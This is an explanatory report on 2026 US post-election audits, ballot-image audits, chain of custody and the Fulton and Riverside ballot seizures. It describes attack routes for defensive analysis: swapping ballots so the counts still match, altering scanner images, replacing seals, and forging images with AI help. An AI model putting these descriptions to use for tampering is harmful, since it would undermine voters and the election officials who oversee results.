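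In its June special session, Georgia's legislature lengthened the list of contests to be audited. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, the new rule covers the contest at the top of the ballot and any contests for president, Congress, governor, lieutenant governor, secretary of state and attorney general. After election day, political leaders also choose one contest for a lesser statewide office to audit. In November 2026, the rule covered six statewide contests and all 14 US House contests.

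The November audit was the largest in Georgia's history. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that auditors examined 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, again at a 5 percent risk limit. They made 1,539,171 checks, each covering one contest on one ballot, and 99.98 percent matched the machine count, leaving roughly 300 differences.

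Texas needed to check far fewer ballots. Its first statewide risk-limiting audit covered the US Senate contest, which the Democrat James Talarico won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. By the ballot-polling formula, confirming a lead of that size at a 5 percent risk limit takes about 420 ballots on average, out of nearly ten million. Georgia's auditors read about 2,500 times as many because they had 20 contests to confirm and counted whole batches, which averaged 1,750 ballots each. Reading more ballots does not make any single Georgia result more certain than the Texas result would be at the same risk limit.

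Pennsylvania audits one or more statewide contests chosen at random. In the 2026 primary, the only contested statewide race was the Republican contest for lieutenant governor, so it was the one audited. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *2026 Primary Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2026) describes how counties uploaded their ballot manifests and batch totals before staff rolled dice on a livestream to make a 20-digit seed. The audit software then picked batches in 15 counties for election workers to count by hand.

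How officials choose which contests to audit affects what an attacker can change without being caught. An attacker can read Georgia's list in advance and attack a contest that isn't on it. A random choice gives every statewide contest some chance of an audit, but it leaves out local ones. Colorado's rule reaches furthest down the ballot. According to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025), every county with voting machines audits a target contest of its own alongside the statewide one. Most county contests are still not audited in any given year.

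Colorado has run these audits since 2017, and the department reports that none has found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction. Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026) reports the same finding for November 2026. Neither Colorado's 2025 announcement nor the Texas press release states the risk limit, which is needed to judge how strong the check was.

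### Whether a failed audit changes the result

An audit can most easily correct a wrong outcome before officials certify it. In November 2025, Colorado officials generated the seed on the 17th, counties finished auditing on the 19th, and county boards had until the 26th to approve their tallies. Forsyth County News' *It's official* (2026) reported that Georgia's auditors finished on November 18, 2026, and that the state certified two days later.

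Texas used to require officials to finish its planned audits before the results became final, but the legislature removed that requirement in 2025. The secretary of state now sets the deadline, according to Verified Voting's *Texas Audit Laws*.

Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas also do not make clear what happens if the paper ballots show a different winner. Georgia officials counted every presidential ballot by hand in 2020 but did not replace the reported totals with the hand count, so Verified Voting considers it unclear whether an audit there is binding. Georgia's statute, in FindLaw's copy, defines the risk limit as the largest probability that a wrong outcome "is not detected or corrected". An audit could satisfy that wording by detecting a wrong outcome without correcting it.

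Pennsylvania's audits rest on a directive from the state's chief election official. Verified Voting notes that the directive could change at any time and does not address whether the audit is binding. In Texas, the Secretary of State's training slides for county officials, *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026), show auditors drawing more ballots until the result meets the risk limit. Radcliffe reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026) that officials may eventually order a full hand recount. The statute does not require them to adopt the recount's result.

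None of this has mattered so far, because these audits have confirmed the reported outcomes. The rules would matter most if an audit found that the reported winner had lost. The officials who had to act on that finding would then be under the greatest pressure to ignore it.

The states also differ in who may watch. Georgia's counties must audit in public view and publish the details within 48 hours. In Pennsylvania the audit is part of the canvass, which is open to candidates, their watchers and their lawyers. Texas counties must post a notice and admit poll watchers, and the Texas Election Code's *Publication of Results* (2026) requires the secretary of state to put the result online within three days after the audit ends. Texas scheduled its first audit for November 19 and 20. News coverage focused on the launch, and few outlets seem to have reported the result by early December.

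### When is an audit risk-limiting?

Georgia hand-counted the votes in its 2020 presidential contest, which Joe Biden won by fewer than 12,000 votes. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger called the count a "100 percent risk-limiting audit" and said it proved that no votes were flipped. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, argues that the audit did not limit risk. He knows of no evidence that the reported outcome was wrong, but he doesn't think the audit provided evidence that it was right.

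Part of Stark's case is about record-keeping in Fulton County, which includes Atlanta. Teams there wrote the count for each batch on a sheet of paper, and other workers typed the sheets into a database. The state posted images of 1,927 sheets, but the database had 1,916 rows. Stark identified 11 sheets missing from the reported totals, with 2,288 votes for Biden, 1,582 for Donald Trump and 65 for the Libertarian candidate. Adding these votes raises the difference between Fulton's hand count and its first machine count from 634 votes to 4,569, or 0.87 percent.

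In one Fulton precinct, Trump had 193 election-day votes in the first machine count, 162 in the machine recount and 243 in the hand count. Stark knew of no investigation into the differences. The auditors also had no ballot manifest showing how many ballots they should find, and counties discovered thousands of uncounted ballots and scans during the audit.

The Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 General Election Risk Limiting Audit* attributes the differences between the hand and machine counts to human error. It cites a study in which hand counts after elections were off by up to 2 percent, and reports that the largest difference in any Georgia county was 0.73 percent. This is a weak defence because Biden won by about a quarter of a percentage point, so errors well within the accepted range could have exceeded his margin. Stark adds that a risk-limiting audit treats the hand count as the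 correct one. Officials who blame every difference on the people counting are assuming that the machines were right, which the audit was supposed to test.

The errors give no reason to think Trump won, though. The 11 missing sheets favoured Biden by 706 votes, so including them would have widened his lead in the hand count. The first count, the hand count and the machine recount all had Biden ahead.

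Georgia has since addressed part of the criticism. It now compares hand counts of random batches with the machine's subtotals, and the Carter Center, which observes elections, reported that an audit of this kind confirmed the state's presidential result in 2024. For the May 2026 audit, the state published every ballot manifest, so Stark's complaint about missing manifests does not apply to that audit. It also published every machine batch total, with a digital fingerprint so that outsiders could check that the totals had not changed since the audit began.

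His other objection still applies. Ballot-marking devices print more than 97 percent of Georgia's ballots, and no audit can check whether they printed what the voters chose. Georgia's statute avoids this problem by defining an incorrect outcome as one that differs from a manual recount of the paper ballots. By that definition its audits can limit risk, and they protect against faulty or hacked scanners. In 2024 auditors counted the printed text instead of the QR codes that the scanners read, according to the AJC, so they would probably have noticed a large mismatch between the two. But "risk-limiting" is a misleading name for an audit of these ballots unless officials explain that they mean only the risk of a miscount.

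A report on the 2024 election, quoted at length by CTVotersCount, a Connecticut site about election audits, argues that Pennsylvania and Nevada also fail to meet the requirements for a true risk-limiting audit. Some voters in both states must use computers to record their votes, including 30 percent of in-person voters in Pennsylvania. The objection is weaker in Pennsylvania than in Georgia, because most Pennsylvania counties use hand-marked ballots, but an attack through the devices could still change the outcome of a close statewide contest.

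The report's further claim that Pennsylvania broke a court settlement by auditing a single contest in 2024 looks mistaken. Verified Voting records that the settlement expired in December 2022, and the passage it quotes required "robust pre-certification audit methods" for all results without naming risk-limiting audits. Counties check other contests in a separate recount of 2 percent of ballots or 2,000, whichever is less. But the statute has no rule for enlarging that sample when the evidence is poor, so the recount does not limit the risk of a wrong winner.

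In Texas, the complaints came from people who wanted a full count. Lara Logan, a former television correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" because it covered only a fraction of the votes, Radcliffe reports. The podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and asked officials to hand-count the race and publish every custody record. With a 12-point lead, a few hundred random ballots can show who won almost as well as a full count, and the dice keep anyone from predicting which ballots will be chosen. Oltmann's request for the custody records is more reasonable, because a random sample can't confirm the winner if the ballots have been tampered with.

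### How Georgia audits pictures of ballots

Raffensperger told Georgia legislators in January 2026 that hand-counting all 16 to 20 contests on a ballot would cost far more than the $5 million they had set aside for counting two. Appel, who wrote the Princeton CITP article on Georgia's image audits, accepts this. A computer can check all the contests, but it needs images of the ballots.

The scanners already take those images as they count. After each election the 159 counties upload the images, the cast-vote records and the results files to Enhanced Voting, a company the state hired. Its software reads the printed text on ballots from BMDs and looks for filled ovals on hand-marked ones. It compares its reading of each image with the scanner's record of that ballot, and its totals for each batch with the reported results. When the software can't read an image, or its reading differs from the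 scanner's record, county staff look at the image and decide.

| Election | Ballot images | Contests | Images needing human review | Ballots with discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 5.3 million | 1,955 | 13,719 | 87 |
| May 2026 | 2,081,900 | 1,785 | 23,655 | 159 |
| June 2026 | 1,111,856 | 91 | 1,149 | 23 |

None of the discrepancies changed a winner. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Results of Ballot Image Audit* (2024) attributes all 87 discrepancies in the 2024 audit to people trying to work out what a voter meant.

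The 2026 audits found machine errors too. *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, describes 12 ballots in Candler County that one scanner counted wrongly. Officials had removed a disqualified candidate from one machine's settings but not from another's, which shifted the positions of the votes and turned a "Yes" on a local sales tax into a "No". The tax question had a margin of more than 12 votes, so the outcome stood, but an error like this could decide a small contest. The risk-limiting audit would not have found the error because that audit covered only the contests for Senate and governor.

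In Fulton County, one central scanner attached an earlier ballot's record to a later ballot three times, and the system counted the wrong votes each time. The company did not determine why. In Muscogee County, human reviewers credited votes on 13 hand-marked ballots to candidates the voters clearly had not chosen.

The report also weakens Raffensperger's argument, based on the June audit, against hand-marked ballots. Seven of the 23 discrepancies came from McDuffie County, where voters had clearly marked a choice and the scanner recorded none, possibly because of a printing fault. Another arose because a county exported its records and its images at different times. The remaining 15 were matters of interpretation. In May, the scanners also miscounted 16 ballots from BMDs, and another 99 BMD images were too poor to read in full.

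Some of the most useful findings don't require reading ballot images. After an earlier election, the audit revealed that Barrow, Peach and Wilkinson counties had included test ballots in their certified results. Appel credits the audit but points out that it caught the mistake through basic reconciliation, which the counties could and should have done themselves. They had not, and the statewide comparison of files ensured that someone checked.

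### What a ballot image can prove

Appel objects that the auditors never see the ballots. They see images saved by the scanner's software, and a hacked scanner could save an image that doesn't match the paper. The files then pass through the county's election computers, whose security Appel considers extremely weak, and over the internet to the company, whose staff could change either the images or the totals. Someone who controlled any of these steps could alter the evidence without touching a ballot.

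Comparing the image with the cast-vote record helps only when the two are independent. A fault that affects only one of them, as in Candler and Fulton, shows up as a mismatch. But both come from the same scanner and pass through the same computers, so an attacker who can change one can probably change the other to match. The audit would then find no mismatch, even though both records were wrong.

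Wilson and colleagues largely concede this. They had no reason to think anyone had tampered with Georgia's data, but their method assumes that counties supply genuine files, and current voting systems do not cryptographically sign images in a way that would let auditors check. They call audits of the paper itself essential for software independence and recommend image audits as an addition. Raffensperger makes a much stronger claim in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Audits Confirm 100% Accuracy in Special Election Runoff Outcome*, saying that the two audits together give voters "100% confirmation that every vote was counted accurately".

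Matt Bernhard, who co-wrote the report, had helped demonstrate the weakness seven years earlier. In *UnclearBallot* (2019), he and three colleagues at the University of Michigan showed that malicious software could automatically alter ballot images so that votes appeared to be for another candidate. They tested the software on a large set of images from a real election and concluded that auditors have to inspect the physical ballots to guard against attacks on computers.

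Software can misread even a faithful ballot image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (2025) trained several machine-learning models to decide whether a voter had filled in an oval. Earlier research had found that such models do this better than simpler methods, so manufacturers have a reason to adopt them. The team printed and scanned ballots designed to fool the models, and some of the ballots succeeded. Most research on such attacks counts one as successful only if it works at least half the time, but in an election 5 percent can be enough. If software missed 5 percent of the votes for a candidate with half of all votes, the margin would move by 2.5 percentage points.

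The researchers used their own models, so their results give no reason to think that Georgia's software misread anything. The paper also discusses how hard the attack would be to carry out in practice. But the results mean that a county could not settle doubts about a machine-learning scanner by running the same images through a second model, since both might make the same mistake.

### Forged images and sampled paper

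Before AI, a large set of ballot images had some value as evidence just because it was hard to fake. A forger had to produce thousands of believable images, with different pen strokes and the usual scanner specks, that agreed with the vote records. *UnclearBallot* showed that specialists could automate this work in 2019. Almost anyone can now edit images convincingly, and AI agents can do much of the programming needed to keep the files consistent. Images that look genuine and match the reported totals are therefore weaker evidence than they were, unless someone compares them with the paper ballots.

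An audit of ballot images remains good evidence against accidents, such as a misconfigured scanner or a clerk uploading a file twice, because nobody is trying to hide them. Georgia's audits found such errors in contests that no hand count would have reached, which is a good reason to keep auditing images. But the images can't replace the paper ballots when the worry is a deliberate attack.

Ballot images can also be useful against an attacker if auditors compare a random sample of ballots with their images, much as the auditors in Merced did. About 300 comparisons would probably expose forgeries covering 1 percent of the ballots, however convincing the forgeries look. Georgia's files would need to be fixed first, because rescanning ballots in five counties reassigned their identifiers. As a result, for 69 ballots the auditors compared one ballot's image with another ballot's record.

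People who audit a sample of paper ballots read the marks directly from the paper, so they don't have to judge whether an image is real. An attacker can't change those marks by altering a file, and would have to reach the ballots themselves or the people who keep them.

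## Chain of custody: showing that the paper is complete and unaltered

The chain of custody is the record of who held the ballots and when. Officials can use it to show that the paper ballots being audited are the ones voters cast, so the public doesn't have to rely only on the officials' assurance.

Physical security, meaning locks, guards and alarms, keeps people away from the ballots, while the custody record shows who came near them. A warehouse can be very hard to break into and still give outsiders no evidence that the ballots are unaltered, for example if only an official they distrust has a key. In a later compliance audit, people use the custody record and other evidence, such as the number of voters who checked in, to judge whether the paper is fit to rely on.

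Custody rules apply from the printing of blank ballots to the last recount or court contest, as Hasen and Wayment (2026) explain in *A Judicial Guide to Search Warrants Seeking Election Materials*. Federal law also requires officials to keep the records of a federal election for 22 months.

### What each safeguard can reveal

No safeguard covers every way of tampering with a pile of ballots, so election offices combine several.

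| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot accounting | Added or missing ballots | An exchange of equal numbers |
| Numbered seals and logs | That someone opened a container | What they did inside, or a seal they replaced convincingly |
| Two people from opposing parties | Tampering or carelessness by one of them | Tampering that both allow |
| Cameras | Handling within view | Anything out of view, or on footage nobody watches |
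| Hand-counted manifest | Ballots that appear or vanish after the count | Earlier changes, and exchanges |
| Early audit | A wrong machine count, before the ballots spend long in storage | Tampering before the audit |

The gap that matters most is in ballot accounting, which compares the number of ballots with the number of voters and so can't detect one ballot being swapped for another. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a county and Alice beats Bob by 50,500 votes to 49,500. An attacker who wants the paper to show that Bob won could add 1,001 ballots for Bob or remove 1,001 of Alice's, but officials would find that the number of ballots didn't match the number of voters. If the attacker instead replaced 501 of Alice's ballots with forged ones for Bob, the paper would show Bob ahead by 50,001 to 49,999, and the numbers of ballots and voters would still match.

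Georgia's election director made the same point to the FBI, according to *Pitts v. United States of America* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2026). Comparing the totals would catch fraudulent absentee ballots if nobody had removed real ones, but not a substitution that kept the totals equal. The director thought large-scale tampering was "barely possible" because so many people are in the room. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the witnesses rather than the totals.

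Seals are supposed to reveal when someone has opened a container to swap its contents. This works only if one worker records the seal's number and another later checks the number and looks for damage. Appel studied the seals on New Jersey's voting machines and concluded in 2011 that the state's way of using them was not effective at all. His study covered machines in one state, so it does not prove that seals on ballot boxes fail everywhere, but it is a good reason to ask officials for evidence that their seals work.

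Fulton County's hand count in 2020 shows how the routine can break down. An independent monitor, Seven Hills Strategies, reported unattended ballots, unsealed ballot bags, and auditors who did not record the bags' seal numbers. An intact seal proves little if nobody recorded its number, because someone could have replaced the original. The monitor found no sign of fraud or dishonesty by any election official.

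Pairing workers from opposing parties helps protect against one corrupt person, because each has a reason to report the other, but it is a poor defence when both are complicit. Cameras add a check that doesn't depend on people staying alert. Hasen and Wayment note that Texas requires video surveillance in counties with more than 100,000 people and treats the recordings as election records. But a poll manager in Fulton told the FBI that some stacks of ballots in 2020 were outside the cameras' view. Recordings are also stored on computers, where an intruder might delete them.

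The ballot manifest is also a custody record. If officials copy its sheet counts from the scanner, hostile software can hide missing or extra ballots by reporting false counts. The software cannot change a count that people make themselves, and the earlier they make it, the more of the storage period the manifest covers.

The sooner an audit finishes, the less time anyone has to tamper with the ballots before they are checked. Colorado's auditors finished about two weeks after the November 2025 election, and later tampering could not change what they had already read in public. Officials still have to guard the paper after the audit, because a recount or court case may need it weeks later.

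Some proposals would make ballots harder to counterfeit. Watermarked or otherwise special paper could expose ballots that an outsider printed on ordinary stock. It would do little against someone with access to blank official ballots, since a forgery on genuine paper has the right watermark. Another proposal is to record each sheet's natural fibre pattern when the voter casts it and compare the patterns later. In principle this could reveal that someone had swapped one ballot for another, which ballot accounting cannot. But a computer would have to record and store the patterns, so the check would again depend on software. Anyone who had recorded the patterns of blank sheets before voters received them could also link voters to their ballots.

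### How much doubt a contest can bear

Most custody faults are accidental, such as a power failure that turns off a camera or a worker who forgets to lock a door. Hasen and Wayment say that trained officials find such faults promptly, record them, disclose them and deal with them under state law, and that small faults do not necessarily taint an outcome.

Whether a fault matters depends on how many ballots it affects and how close the contest was. Suppose workers find a broken seal on a container of 400 ballots. In the worst case, somebody swapped all of them, which would have moved the margin by 800 votes. The outcome is still safe if the reported winner leads by 5,000 votes, but not if the lead is 300. Stark's phantom ballots, which stand in for missing sheets, follow similar logic.

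This calculation works only when officials know how far the fault extends, so good records are useful even after the security they document has failed. A log that shows which container somebody opened limits the doubt to that container. If the log is missing, or someone had access to the whole warehouse, the doubt could extend to every ballot stored there.

In the 2025 mayoral election in Hamtramck, Michigan, officials could not account for 37 absentee ballots on election night. They later found the ballots in a clerk's office, opened but uncounted, and the county's canvassing board refused to count them because of doubts about their custody. The leading candidate had won by six votes at certification and by 11 after a hand recount, both smaller than the number of uncounted ballots. If all 37 held valid votes for one of the two leading candidates, the runner-up would need 25 of them to win.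 A court ordered the county to review the ballots, and in June 2026 officials found another uncounted ballot in a storage area. Parks (2026) reported in *Ballot seizures seemed impossible. Now judges are training on what to do* that the race was still in dispute in September.

Discarding the Hamtramck ballots took away the votes of people who had done nothing wrong. A rule that officials must discard every ballot with a custody fault would also be easy to abuse, because an attacker could cancel a precinct's votes by breaking the seals on its boxes. A compliance audit should therefore establish what a fault could have changed before anyone decides whether to exclude ballots. If the possible change is larger than the margin, the audit should report that the paper cannot confirm the winner.

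### The FBI and Fulton County's 2020 ballots

On January 28, 2026, FBI agents took more than 600 boxes of 2020 election records from a warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia. The county's clerk of court had kept them under seal in a restricted-access area of the building. Hasen and Wayment write that this appears to be the first time the federal government has seized past election records over the objection of state election officials.

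To get the warrant, an FBI agent swore an affidavit about irregularities in the county's election. It described missing ballot images, ballots scanned more than once, mistakes in the hand count, and absentee ballots that looked too clean to have come through the mail. The county had also said that the printed machine totals for about 315,000 ballots lacked the proper signatures. The agent wrote that these faults would violate federal law if they "were the result of intentional action". He cited the 22-month rule and a law that forbids knowingly counting false ballots.

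Some of the allegations concerned ballot accounting. Fulton's first machine count covered 528,777 ballots and its machine recount 527,925, a difference of 852. Joe Biden won Georgia by nearly 12,000 votes, so 852 missing ballots could not account for his lead. A discrepancy of that size is still a fault, and officials should be able to explain it.

Checking a poll manager's account of unusually clean ballots requires examining the paper. The manager remembered a box of 110 absentee ballots in which 107 had identical votes, no folds and an unusual texture. State officials said that every election has unfolded absentee ballots, because staff copy the votes from damaged ballots onto fresh ones. The county's expert, Ryan Macias, said that unfolded ballots are normal, especially among military and overseas voters. Georgia law requires workers to label the copies, so someone who examined the paper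 ballots could test at least part of the official explanation. Since January, though, any finding from those ballots depends on trusting the FBI's custody as well as the county's.

The county asked a federal court to order the records returned. Fulton County's *Petitioners' Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) argued that:

- the affidavit gave no evidence that anyone had acted intentionally, and described errors that happen in almost every election;
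- it left out facts from earlier investigations, and information that discredited its witnesses;
- the five-year limitation periods for both crimes had expired;
- the seizure interfered with Georgia's authority over its own elections, and with a pending state case about the same records;
- the Justice Department was using a criminal warrant to get around its own civil lawsuit for the records.

The county also wanted documents showing exactly what the agents had taken and how they had handled it.

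The Justice Department replied in the United States' *Response in Opposition to Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) that courts grant motions for the return of property only in the most extraordinary cases. It argued that Fulton County was not the proper party to ask for the records and had no Fourth Amendment rights in these circumstances. At the hearing, its lawyers said that civil and criminal investigations often run in parallel, according to Brumback's *Justice Department can keep 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County in Georgia* (2026).

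Judge J.P. Boulee refused the county's request on May 6. Under binding precedent, a court should intervene before any charges only if the government has shown "callous disregard" for constitutional rights and other factors also favour intervention. He found that an affidavit need not establish every element of a crime. On the alleged evasion of the civil case, he noted that a White House appointee referred the matter to the FBI on the morning of January 5, before the clerk moved to dismiss the civil case that evening. A witness had also said that someone might have modified ballot images as late as January 2024, which would be within the limitation period.

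Boulee also doubted that the county needed the originals. The government had given it digital copies, and the clerk had once asked for permission to destroy the records. He wrote that the seizure was "certainly not perfect" but did not meet the standard.

The ruling decided who could hold the ballots. The court did not have to decide whether they are still good evidence of how Fulton voted in 2020. The digital copies don't settle that question because the FBI made them after it took the paper, and people who suspect the FBI of changing ballots have no reason to trust its scans. People who already distrusted the county may consider the FBI's custody an improvement. An independent record of the transfer, made while both sides watched, would have given each side something to check.

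In a footnote, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia left the county another chance if the government kept the records longer than it needed to bring charges. The county "may well be able to establish callous disregard" at that point, the court wrote. According to *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (Groves, 2026), by late November the FBI had held the county's records for ten months and assigned about 260 analysts to check records, but no charges had resulted.

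In a later dispute over the copies, a state judge ordered the county on November 24 to give them, unredacted, to Georgia's State Election Board, whose Republican majority has pursued the records for years. The county appealed, partly because it feared that disclosure would threaten ballot secrecy. ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (2026) reported that the judge suspended her order the next day while the appeal is pending.

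### The sheriff and Riverside County's ballots

In February 2026 Chad Bianco, the sheriff of Riverside County, California, seized about 650,000 ballots from a November 2025 special election in which voters had approved new congressional districts that favoured Democrats. Bianco was then running for governor as a Republican.

A citizens' group had told the Riverside County sheriff that the county counted roughly 45,000 more votes than the number of ballots it received. ABC News' *California Supreme Court orders Riverside County sheriff to return 650,000 seized ballots* (2026) reports that the registrar, who runs the county's elections, answered that the group had misread the data and that the real gap was 103. That is about one ballot in 6,300. The ballot measure carried the county by roughly 80,000 votes and passed easily statewide, so even 45,000 false votes in its favour would not have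 changed the result in the county.

The complaint was about ballot accounting, and observers could have checked it without anyone taking the ballots away. They could have compared the group's figures with the registrar's records and, if they still disagreed, watched workers count the sheets in the registrar's building.

Under a warrant dated February 9, deputies removed 1,086 boxes of ballots, averaging about 600 ballots each. Under a second warrant, they took 426 boxes of other election materials. Democracy Docket's *California Supreme Court confronts GOP sheriff who seized 650,000 ballots* describes a sergeant's sworn declaration that staff unsealed ballot boxes and counted for about two hours before Bianco told them to stop. He later began a count supervised by an independent, court-appointed special master, but suspended it within days. On April 8, the California Supreme Court ordered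 him to stop handling the ballots while it considered the case.

Bianco's lawyer argued that the ballots were evidence like any other, which the state's Penal Code lets officers seize with a lawful warrant. Four voters sued for the ballots' return. Their petition, the UCLA Voting Rights Project's *Cervantes v. Bianco* (2026), argues in its headings that the Elections Code prescribes how officials must handle ballots and that a warrant does not allow a sheriff to create new custody procedures. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate case because Bianco had ignored his orders to stop. Bonta argued that California's constitution gives the attorney general direct supervision over sheriffs.

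At the hearing in August, Justice Goodwin Liu said it "seems bizarre" that a sheriff might be able to seize ballots during an investigation and then have to hand them back for the prosecution, according to News From The States.

All seven justices ruled against Bianco on September 24. GMSR's *Cervantes v. Bianco* (2026), a law firm's page on the case, quotes the central passage. Under the Elections Code, voted ballots may "in no event" be "taken from the custody of the elections official", and the court held that this applies even during a criminal investigation. It noted that the code offers other ways to investigate and prove misconduct without endangering the ballots. In the attorney general's case, the court found that Bonta had acted within his authority. Bianco told Ramirez (2026), in *State Supreme Court Rules Against Bianco In Election Investigation Cases*, that the justices had interpreted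 the law according to their own opinions, but he agreed to comply.

The ballots were back with the registrar by September 29. A few hours before their return was reported, the voters' lawyers had written asking when and where their clients could watch the transfer. Ramirez (2026), in *Ballots, Other Election Materials Returned To Riverside County ROV*, could not establish whether the sheriff's office received the letter before it returned the materials. According to the UCLA Voting Rights Project, the voters had also asked the court in June to require an account of how the ballots were handled outside the registrar's custody and whether any seals or records were damaged.

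That account matters more to the ballots' value as evidence than their return does. If a reliable log shows that deputies opened, say, 20 boxes, about 12,000 ballots are in doubt, and tampering with them could have changed the margin by at most 24,000 votes. If nobody can say which boxes the deputies opened, all 650,000 ballots are in doubt.

California's rule protects custody better than the standard the federal court applied in Georgia, because a Californian who wants the ballots back does not have to prove callous disregard. But the California court applied state law to a county sheriff, and did not decide whether the same law would stop federal agents with a federal warrant.

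### Seizing ballots before the result is final

By the time the FBI took Fulton's ballots, officials had counted Georgia's presidential votes three times and certified the result, and the winner had served a full term. The seizure could damage the historical record and public trust, but it could not change who held office. Riverside's measure had passed by a wide margin, so the ballots there were also unlikely to change the result. If agents took ballots in a close contest before certification, officials might lose the only evidence that could settle who won.

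Officials would have to stop counting, auditing and recounting, or continue without the seized paper, while the legal deadlines for certification still applied. They might not know how many ballots had come back, because the seizure would also interrupt the work of accounting for them. If agents take mail ballots before staff have processed them, each ballot is still in an envelope with the voter's name on it, so whoever opens it can see how that person voted.

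Police keep custody records too, but for a different purpose. If the record for a seized weapon has a gap, a criminal court can give the evidence less weight or exclude it. Excluding a county's ballots, however, would take away its residents' votes. Investigators also usually work in secret, whereas ballots remain convincing evidence partly because observers from all sides can watch people handle them.

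Under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors should avoid overt steps in a ballot-fraud case until officials have certified the result and all recounts and contests are over. This is internal policy, so it gives a candidate little protection if the department ignores it. A warrant needs a judge's approval, but the judge is usually a magistrate who has no special knowledge of elections and normally hears only from the investigators.

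Hasen and Wayment wrote their guide for those judges and published it on September 9, 2026, eight weeks before the midterms. They advise a judge to:

1. check that the law allows the seizure and that the affidavit gives specific, credible evidence of a crime, including willful conduct where the crime requires it;
2. consider delaying the search until officials have certified the result and courts have settled any disputes;
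3. notify election officials and hear from them first, where feasible;
4. let investigators have copies while officials keep the originals;
5. consider other limits, such as a narrower search or permission to observe the count;
6. if a search has gone ahead, hear requests for the ballots' return quickly and consider publishing the warrant.

Hearing from election officials would probably have helped in both 2026 cases. A registrar could have explained the alleged gap of 45,000 votes, and Fulton's staff could have told the magistrate about earlier investigations of the same complaints. Maureen O'Connor, a former chief justice of Ohio, told Parks that a judge should question witnesses under oath in open court before allowing a seizure during an election.

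Notice is a problem when the officials may themselves be the suspects. Hasen and Wayment quote the lawyers Justin Levitt and John Keller, who say that federal authorities must be able to act fast if officials are about to destroy records illegally, including by seizing the materials under a warrant. Levitt and Keller would still limit nearly every search to inspection or copying while results are pending, with a state or local election official sharing custody of the originals.

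Copies will not always be enough for an honest investigation. A scan can show that two ballots have the same stray mark, but it probably can't show whether a sheet has an unusual texture. For a claim like the one about Fulton's clean ballots, investigators would need to handle the paper. They could do so without the boxes leaving the election office, with both parties present and a camera running.

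Legal experts told Parks in September that a seizure during a live election was still an extreme and unlikely scenario. But Hasen still took it seriously because, he said, "you can't unscramble the egg", and one state's election office had held three statewide trainings on it that year.

### What an audit does with a broken trail

Custody is one of the few parts of an election where AI has done little to reduce the effort an attack takes. Somebody still has to enter the room, get past the seals and leave the right number of sheets behind, and AI does not let an attacker do this from another country. AI saves labour in finding software flaws, but that is little help in tampering with paper, which still takes many people if the attack covers many counties.

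AI can still threaten custody indirectly. Some offices keep their logs, door records and video on networked computers, and an intruder who altered those could hide a real entry or invent a false one. Paper logs that two people sign at the time are harder to change remotely. AI also makes it easy to produce long, plausible analyses of election data that allege missing or extra ballots. The Riverside complaint came from a single group of citizens and, if the registrar is right, rested on a misreading. A sheriff or magistrate who receives a hundred such analyses may have trouble telling which justify a search.

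The paper needs careful guarding because a risk-limiting audit cannot distinguish a forged ballot from a real one. If the scanners in the county where Alice won by 1,000 votes counted correctly, but somebody later replaced 501 of her ballots with ballots for Bob, the paper would show Bob as the winner. Alice's reported victory would look like an error to the auditors, and a 5 percent risk limit would give them at least a 95 percent chance of going on to a full hand count. If that count were binding, Bob would take office. A stricter risk limit of 1 percent would raise the chance of installing the wrong candidate to at least 99 percent.

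Drawing a larger sample does not help, because every extra ballot comes from the same pile. A conflict between the paper and the machines shows that someone or something has changed one of the two records, but hacked scanners and an intact pile could produce the same figures. To decide which record to believe, officials have to go back to the seals, the logs and the people who signed them. If those do not settle the matter, a court must rely on whatever other evidence exists or order a new election.

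## Officials who are deceived, coerced or complicit

A custody log helps a court only if the people who signed it knew what they were signing and were free to refuse. They may have been tricked by an impostor, threatened, or part of the scheme. The authority above them may also be dishonest, and it can withdraw support from them or send investigators. These cases are all called manipulating officials, but each threatens different premises of the argument for evidence-based elections, and different people are in a position to notice each one.

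| Official | Premises most at risk | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived by an impostor | Usually none; safekeeping of the paper, if the impostor obtains ballots | The person the impostor imitated, or a colleague who must approve the request |
| Threatened | Reading the sample; ordering the full hand count | The official, who may be afraid to say so |
| Willing insider | Safekeeping of the paper; honest reading of the sample | Co-workers, and observers from other parties |
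| Serving a hostile authority | The binding hand count; the public's view of it | Almost everyone, though few may have the power to stop it |

The table assumes that voters mark their ballots by hand. If a computer prints the ballots, anyone who tricks or recruits an official may also gain access to the printing software, so the paper may not record what voters chose.

### An impostor in Mesa County

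In 2021 a man with someone else's badge attended a software update at the elections office of Mesa County, Colorado. The deception needed no AI, because the county clerk vouched for him. In the Colorado Court of Appeals opinion *People v. Peters*, Judge Tow (2026) describes the evidence the jury heard.

State employees were visiting each county to install new election software. Mesa County asked if the public could watch. Jesse Romero, who managed the state's team, refused, partly for security reasons, and suggested showing people the security camera footage instead. He told every county that only authorised staff could attend, that the county had to name them a week ahead, and that his team would leave if it found anyone else there.

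Tina Peters, the clerk, falsely told her staff that a man named Gerald Wood was a new administrative assistant, and at her request her deputy got him a badge that opened the room with the election equipment. Wood handed the badge back, and another outsider, Conan Hayes, used it. Peters also had the deputy turn off the room's cameras. Hayes copied the election server the day before the update, attended the update under Wood's name, and copied the server again afterwards.

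Romero relied on the false identity, as did the state employee who performed the update and the county employee who set up Wood's computer access. All three testified that they would have acted differently if they had known the truth.

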